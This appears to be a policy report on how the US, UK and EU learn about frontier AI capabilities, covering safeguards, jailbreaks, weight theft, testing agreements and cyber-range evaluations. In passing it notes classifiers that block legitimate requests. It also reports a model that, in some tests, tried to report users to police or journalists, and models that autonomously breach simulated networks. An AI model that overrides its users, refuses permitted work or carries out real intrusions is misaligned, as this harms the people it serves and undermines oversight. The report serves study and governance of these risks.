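# Government Knowledge of Frontier AI Capabilities as a Basis for Release, Customer Verification and Security Rules

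## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and why

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build these models, and since 2024 some have let government testers try new models before customers get them. Governments now use this testing in decisions about particular products. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to one model three days after its launch, and asked the developer of another to release it first to a small group of vetted partners. Officials have to decide whether a model may be released, to whom, and under what protections, while knowing far less about it than the company that trained it.

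Governments have less expertise in frontier AI than is usual for a technology that matters this much to security. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work on nuclear weapons, and Pentagon-funded research produced the early internet, so the state had its own experts from the start. Private companies have led AI since the rise of deep learning, as Egan, Michaels and Withers point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They call the result "a public problem in private hands", meaning that the government is responsible for protecting the country but the firms have most of the technical understanding.

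Rapid AI progress makes the gap worse. Egan and colleagues cite a test of practical virology knowledge on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo beat 43 percent of experts in July 2023. Most virologists in a survey expected no model to overtake a top virology team until after 2030. By 2025 another OpenAI model, o3, beat 94 percent of experts and matched the top tier. A health ministry that planned around the virologists' forecast would have started preparing years too late.

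### What stands between a user and a model

A model is a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so customers send requests and get back answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

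A developer that keeps its model closed can add safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving harmful help. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and have staff monitor use for suspicious patterns. Many developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. For example, the US company Anthropic uses classifiers with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

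A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, sometimes just an unusually worded prompt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. It acknowledges that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Someone who steals the model's weights does not need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, because the classifiers remain on the developer's servers.

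### Capability and the risk of deployment

A model's capability is what it can do without safeguards. The risk of deploying it is the harm to expect from giving it to particular people under particular safeguards. One can easily be high while the other is low, so an official who looks only at capability may block a well-safeguarded model or approve a weaker one that has no safeguards.

Anthropic's June releases are an unusually clear example because Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the classifiers on, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A test of raw capability would give the same result for both. With the classifiers running, however, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive cyber tasks Anthropic set. Nobody tried to evade the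 safeguards in those runs, so the result does not show what a determined user could do.

The same distinction explains how quickly Anthropic changed course. In April it judged a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only selected organizations use it. Less than three months later it released a public version, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The capability had not declined, and Anthropic based its case for release on better safeguards. An official who wanted to check that case would have had to attack the safeguards, because more capability tests could not have settled it.

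### Five things an official would need to know

Governments first need to know what a model can do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers had not known about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. Results like these give officials reason to pay attention, but they don't show how much damage a release would cause. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, often miss important capabilities. It adds that turning a benchmark score into a level of risk is hard, and that drawing a clear red line is even harder.

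Governments also need to know what a model adds to tools already available. This is usually called uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that a person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. A model that explains a well-known attack provides very little uplift. Much of the June dispute over Fable 5 was about uplift, because Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Egan and colleagues observe that once a frontier model shows some capability, cheaper, foreign and open-weight models reliably show it soon afterwards. Officials who assess uplift in the spring should therefore assess it again in the autumn. The same pattern means that examining frontier models early can show governments which capabilities many more people will soon have.

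Officials also need to know how well safeguards hold up against people trying to break them. Figures from ordinary use are of little help, because ordinary users are not trying to break the safeguards. Safeguards can also fail by refusing legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it expected to be harmless. This made dangerous requests less likely to get through, but it also annoyed programmers.

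Classifiers work poorly on requests whose danger depends on the sender. "Find the security holes in this code" is a sensible request from a hospital's security team but an alarming one from a criminal. No filter can tell the two apart from the text alone, so it can help to know who would use the model. Companies often don't know this themselves. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everybody.

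All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model, so governments also need to know how well the weights are protected. Researchers at CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, consider the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. They think even developing the option to secure some weights against state-level attackers could take years, because the same models are in constant use by huge numbers of people the developer has no reason to trust.

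The table pairs each kind of knowledge with the decision that depends on it most.

| What an official needs to know | Decision it mainly informs |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | Whether the model needs special review before release |
| What it adds to tools already available | Whether holding it back would prevent any harm |
| How well its safeguards hold | Which protections to require, and when to widen or withdraw access |
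| Who would use it | Which customers get access, and after what checks |
| How well its weights are protected | How much security to require of the laboratory |

A good answer in one row of the table can make up for a bad answer in another, up to a point. For example, a model with weak safeguards may still be suitable for release to forty vetted defenders, but it is hard to think of anything that would make up for stolen weights.

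A developer knows its model best, but government agencies have classified knowledge of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons that a company cannot match. These agencies may be the only ones able to tell whether a worrying answer from the model would work in practice. Developers and governments therefore need to share information with each other.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal that governments should monitor AI systematically predates the models that now worry them. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set it out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Clark had earlier been policy director at OpenAI, which released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 so that people could study the risks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats that staged release as the precedent for today's restricted launches.

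Whittlestone and Clark asked governments to build permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted officials to test deployed systems for harms, follow research through publications and benchmarks, and assess how mature AI was in fields that mattered for policy. Many of their proposals were modest, such as small pilot projects and tests of facial recognition for racial bias. But they also suggested that a government might act to correct the balance if it saw offensive security applications developing much faster than defensive ones, which is close to the question officials faced in 2026.

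They predicted that otherwise the information gap between companies and governments would widen, new products would surprise policymakers, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow. The events of June 2026 fit this prediction at least in part. No legislature passed a law, but the Commerce Department issued an order three days after a launch, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

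In a footnote to their 2021 plan, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would look at what was commercially available and would not seek more access than a standard customer could expect. That was a reasonable way to reassure companies at the time, but it is now outdated. By April 2026, standard customers could not buy the model that mattered most, so a government following the footnote would have had to learn about it from the press release.

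By then the United States and Britain had testing bodies with better access than that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for national security risks. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. Its British government counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests leading American models before release.

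*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan and colleagues, started from these bodies. It named situational awareness as one of three capacities the US government needed, alongside the ability to change policy quickly and to respond to incidents. Situational awareness means, roughly, current and detailed knowledge of what AI models can do, who has them and how well they are protected. The paper mainly argued that this knowledge gives more time to prepare. Many of the best responses to a dangerous capability don't involve regulating AI. Utilities can harden their networks and health agencies can build up biodefense, but both take a long time and are unlikely to start before somebody sees the need.

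Their requests went well beyond those of 2021. They wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks across the federal government, with its funding raised to $59.2 million a year from the $10–20 million it received in fiscal year 2025. They asked Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They also wanted the White House science office to plan compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures proved inadequate. But they opposed heavy rules based on speculative risks, and presented better knowledge as the way to avoid such rules.

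RUSI, a London defense think tank, is warier. In a commentary, it accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but objects that a narrow group is deciding who may use these models, on terms outsiders can't see. It also argues that focusing closely on the newest closed models can distract from open-weight models, users' skill, and basic security measures such as proper authentication. Both objections have merit. The five questions above concern one model at a time, so a government could answer all of them about Fable 5 and still be badly informed about the overall threat.

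The worry about unseen terms grew in June 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, took on a formal role. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the order itself does not define the term.

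### Timeline of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the restricted model from April. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both from June, are two versions of its successor.

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and software maintainers using it for defense.
- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
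- 2 June: Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.
- 5 June: Trump issued a memorandum on adopting frontier models for national security work, which also covers data center security, as the Congressional Research Service summarized it.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
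- 12 June: The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all customers.
- 25 June: Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that the next OpenAI launch would be a restricted one.
- 26 June: OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, at the government's request, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*.
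- 26 June: The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a change that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available again worldwide.
- 8 July: Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the Commerce Department had ended a preview limited to about 20 partners.
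- August: The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework, an official told CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- September: The White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 6 October: Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its advanced cyber capabilities for qualifying security professionals.
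- 13 October: With the framework still unpublished, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

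## How governments learn what unreleased models can do

Most of what a government knows about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it. Officials can ask for documents, test the model themselves, or hear from people who work with it, such as outside evaluators and employees. The table lists the main channels in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

| Channel | What officials receive | When | Duty |
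|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Training plans, security measures, the company's own test results | Before and during training | Compulsory |
| CAISI agreements | Access to the model, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | Voluntary |
| UK AISI | Access to the model | Before and after release | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Notice of large models, documentation, incident reports | From training onwards | Compulsory |
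| US state laws | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Mostly at or after release | Compulsory |
| Evaluators inside companies | Published reports, after any redactions | When the evaluators publish | Voluntary |

### Reports triggered by training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) to decide which companies had to report to the government. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

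As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text (a word or part of one). A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. The order's threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their maximum speed.

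Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

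The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that proposed regular reports. Every quarter, companies would have listed the large training runs they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. A notice on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October, so officials could have heard about a model months before it existed.

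The rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about the industries that supply national defense. BIS argued that the military would need these models, so officials had to know which ones existed and whether they were safe and secure. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which seems a small burden for firms that can afford such training runs.

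But BIS would have received each company's written test results rather than its models, so it could easily have missed a capability that the company had missed. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By November of that year, according to Egan and colleagues, all information sharing between AI companies and the federal government was voluntary.

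Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the finished model will be. But it is a poor measure of danger, partly because models trained with less compute soon catch up with frontier ones. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that further training, or software that helps a model use tools and work in steps, can also bring out abilities that the original training run did not reveal. The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower because a specialized model might be dangerous with that much less compute.

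The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 falls under the European rules but would have fallen below the threshold in the American order, even though it is equally dangerous in both places. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the American threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. A compute threshold is therefore best treated as a screen that helps officials decide which companies to question and which models to test.

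Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, instead uses a classified threshold for cyber capability. This is closer to what officials care about, but nobody knows whether the order covers a model until someone tests it. Compute reporting could give testers advance notice of new models.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets access to the models themselves. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five major laboratories, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

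The fullest public account of the terms of CAISI's agreements with developers is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

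The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so officials can use secret knowledge about weapons without revealing it to the company. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for testing and no right to see training records or the company's own results. Developers "frequently", but not always, supply versions with reduced safeguards. Outsiders also have trouble checking the details. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

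Companies can also stop cooperating, and Egan and colleagues give reasons they might. One frontier developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results could expose it to liability and regulation. Publishing unfavorable findings can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, in some tests, tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Other researchers then found similar behavior in several competitors' models.

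There is still a decent case for the voluntary approach. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how CAISI and UK AISI had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks. A company that gets free help from skilled attackers has a reason to keep inviting them, and it might be less open with a regulator that could use the results against it. But this incentive is weakest when a test might delay a valuable product, which is when the government most needs the results.

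Executive Order 14409 sets up government access to models before release, but this access is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licensing or clearance.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also depends on companies' cooperation and has no direct regulatory powers, but it seems to learn more from its access than CAISI does. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. However, the companies write these documents and might have left out CAISI's findings, particularly classified ones.

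UK AISI is also better connected within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The interim director who joined in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. An agreement to share research and model testing lets American officials, in principle, learn about American models from the British. But this depends on American companies being free to show the British those models. One of Conner's October questions about the unpublished US framework was whether it restricts this.

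The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. The developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, secure them, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

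These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The report explains the company's tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Signatories also agree to file a first report on an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious security breach such as stolen weights, and ten days if it involves a death. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only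 the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The AI Office has a legal right to the information but may not receive the full report until the day of the launch, while CAISI in Washington often gets to test the model earlier despite having no such right. The AI Office does have the staff to read the reports. Egan and colleagues put its starting budget at about $54 million and its staff at more than 100 experts.

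### State laws and whistleblowers

Without a comprehensive federal law, American states have introduced their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

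Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, although officials would surely want to hear about it before anyone is hurt. The European code's five-day deadline has no such condition. California may pass reports on to the federal government, but the law doesn't set up a routine for this.

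New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could catch a company that publishes a good framework and then ignores it, which a publication requirement alone can't do.

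Governments learn more from these laws about how companies manage risk than about what a particular model can do. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Employees can speak up much earlier, since they may see worrying results while a model is still in training.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies argued that this is not enough because many of the risks that worry them aren't yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no law has been broken. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Most other staff, such as an engineer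 who happens to notice a problem, don't get the same protection.

CSET proposes a secure federal line that employees could use to tell CAISI or BIS when their company breaks its own safety commitments or otherwise threatens national security. It adds that paying whistleblowers may be appropriate, as in other industries, because they often damage their careers by reporting. The line could help the government learn about models that a company declines to show it, since the company would find it harder to keep every employee quiet.

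### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

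OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can see things that a government tester with a few weeks' access to a finished model can't, such as how a company uses a model internally or responds to a bad test result. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), noted that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

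Officials mostly learn what evaluators publish, which may be late and incomplete. Redacting trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker is reasonable, but these may be the details an agency needs most. One remedy would be to let evaluators send an unredacted report to a government body with the right security clearances.

The White House has encouraged this use of outside evaluators. In a voluntary accord that President Trump announced in the autumn, companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press reported that the administration has not said how it will check that companies are complying. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role the accord leaves for government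 testing. One role is classified testing, which private evaluators usually can't do.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Someone who discovers a dangerous capability may not know whom to tell, and the agency that hears about it may not be the one that can respond. To address both problems, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse in 2024 for reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that pose a serious risk to public safety or security but may also be useful for defense. They adapted the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers report software flaws privately so that the maker can fix them before attackers find out.

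The proposal has three roles:

- **Finders** discover the capability. They include AI developers, people who evaluate models, and independent researchers.
- **A coordinator**, an office that Congress would choose within the government, receives the reports and passes on the important ones.
- **Defenders** investigate and respond. These are mainly government agencies with assigned areas of risk, but AI companies and providers of computing power can also act.

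O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer finds, before release, that its model has a new ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the relevant agencies. The agencies and the developer then use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure before the public hears about it. In another scenario, somebody improves an open-source biological design tool enough to give real help with designing pathogens. Such a tool could fall below any compute threshold and never reach CAISI for testing, so a report from a researcher might be the government's only warning.

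The 2024 paper found that companies had reasons not to report and that the government was poorly placed to use the reports Executive Order 14110 required. It also found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. The TRAINS taskforce now helps by bringing together experts from several agencies, but it gives feedback on evaluations, which is a much smaller job than being responsible for the response.

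Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, companies afraid of liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as has happened with the American hotline for child abuse images. Others might not report at all if they doubted that the law protected them. The paper therefore recommends a common language for describing reports and ranking their urgency. It does not address how to test for the capabilities.

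A collection of such reports would also attract spies. BIS faced a smaller version of this problem in 2024, when it asked for advice on storing the "extremely sensitive" information it planned to collect. The basic idea still seems sound, and the burden seems fairly small compared with the harm that could follow if a warning reaches nobody who can act on it. CSET has since suggested a similar coordinating role for CAISI or BIS.

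### Whether CAISI can do the work

CAISI has little money for its present work and would need more to run a clearinghouse. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Egan and colleagues put UK AISI's funding for the same fiscal year at $88 million.

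Estimates of how much funding CAISI needs are rough. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs about $100 million a year. That is well above what Egan and colleagues proposed, though Obernolte told fellow lawmakers that nobody could yet know the exact amount. The House science committee unanimously approved his bill in June 2026 with $20 million a year. Transformer attributes the lower sum to a House rule that capped what the committee could authorize.

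Despite its budget, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". This might work for individual projects, but CAISI would keep losing people who had learned how to test the newest models.

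CAISI's leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. By then the center had also stopped publishing its research.

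CAISI's legal position is weak too. No law sets out its present duties, and neither the AI companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. In June, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the Commerce Department forced it offline. According to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. With a larger budget, CAISI would have given those people better information, but they could still have ignored it.

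Obernolte's bill would establish CAISI in law and commission a study of whether it needs more powers or belongs elsewhere in government. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill from February that would also establish it in law. A more ambitious House draft would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier developers to hire one, though developers could ignore the auditor's advice. Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder for a president to abolish or sideline it, and might make jobs there more attractive, but it wouldn't by itself oblige a company to hand over a model.

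The administration has been drawing CAISI closer to the White House. By October it had renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, described a plan for three senior agency officials to move there and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press found that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

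Supporters of the change think it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also give the testers a hearing they didn't get in June. Critics fear that political officials will soften or bury unwelcome findings. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell while CAISI publishes nothing.

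## How dangerous capabilities are measured

Much of the detailed public evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes many of its test results. The newest, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

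Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had spent five months building the test network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Even professional evaluators underestimated what models would be able to do by the end of the year.

Zero Energy is the latest in a series of tests that UK AISI has made harder as models improved. AISI measures cyber capability mainly with short hacking puzzles, simulated networks, and estimates of the longest task a model can handle.

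### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks are hacking puzzles borrowed from competitions among security specialists. Testers set up a computer system with a weakness and hide a "flag" in it, usually a short string of text. The model has to find the weakness and exploit it to retrieve the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Models solved under 9 percent of apprentice tasks in 2023 and around half by 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's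 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That figure averages five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens. A larger budget lets a model try more approaches.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level within weeks. In a comparison reported by gentic.news, it scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, a little below the figure UK AISI had published in April. Gaps of a few points probably don't mean much. It matters more that two companies had reached that level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

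Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack may need dozens of steps in a row. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete a 32-step attack in about 19 percent of attempts (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). If its reliability rises to 98 percent per step, it will complete the attack about 52 percent of the time. A small improvement on puzzles can therefore mean a large improvement in complete attacks, which a tester who looks only at puzzles could easily miss.

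### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services with weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan an attack, carry out the steps and recover when something fails. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The network has about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

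In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The average distinguishes a model that nearly finished from one that made no progress, even though both count as failures.

Mythos Preview could not complete UK AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

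UK AISI then received a later version of the same model. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. An official relying on the April results would have been out of date by mid-May. This is a problem for any system of pre-release testing, since testers may receive a weaker version than customers eventually get.

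CAISI used the same range in July 2026, when it and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then, four publicly released closed models had solved the range.

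The table gives the main results. The last column shows the 95 percent confidence interval for each success rate.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
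| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

### Zero Energy

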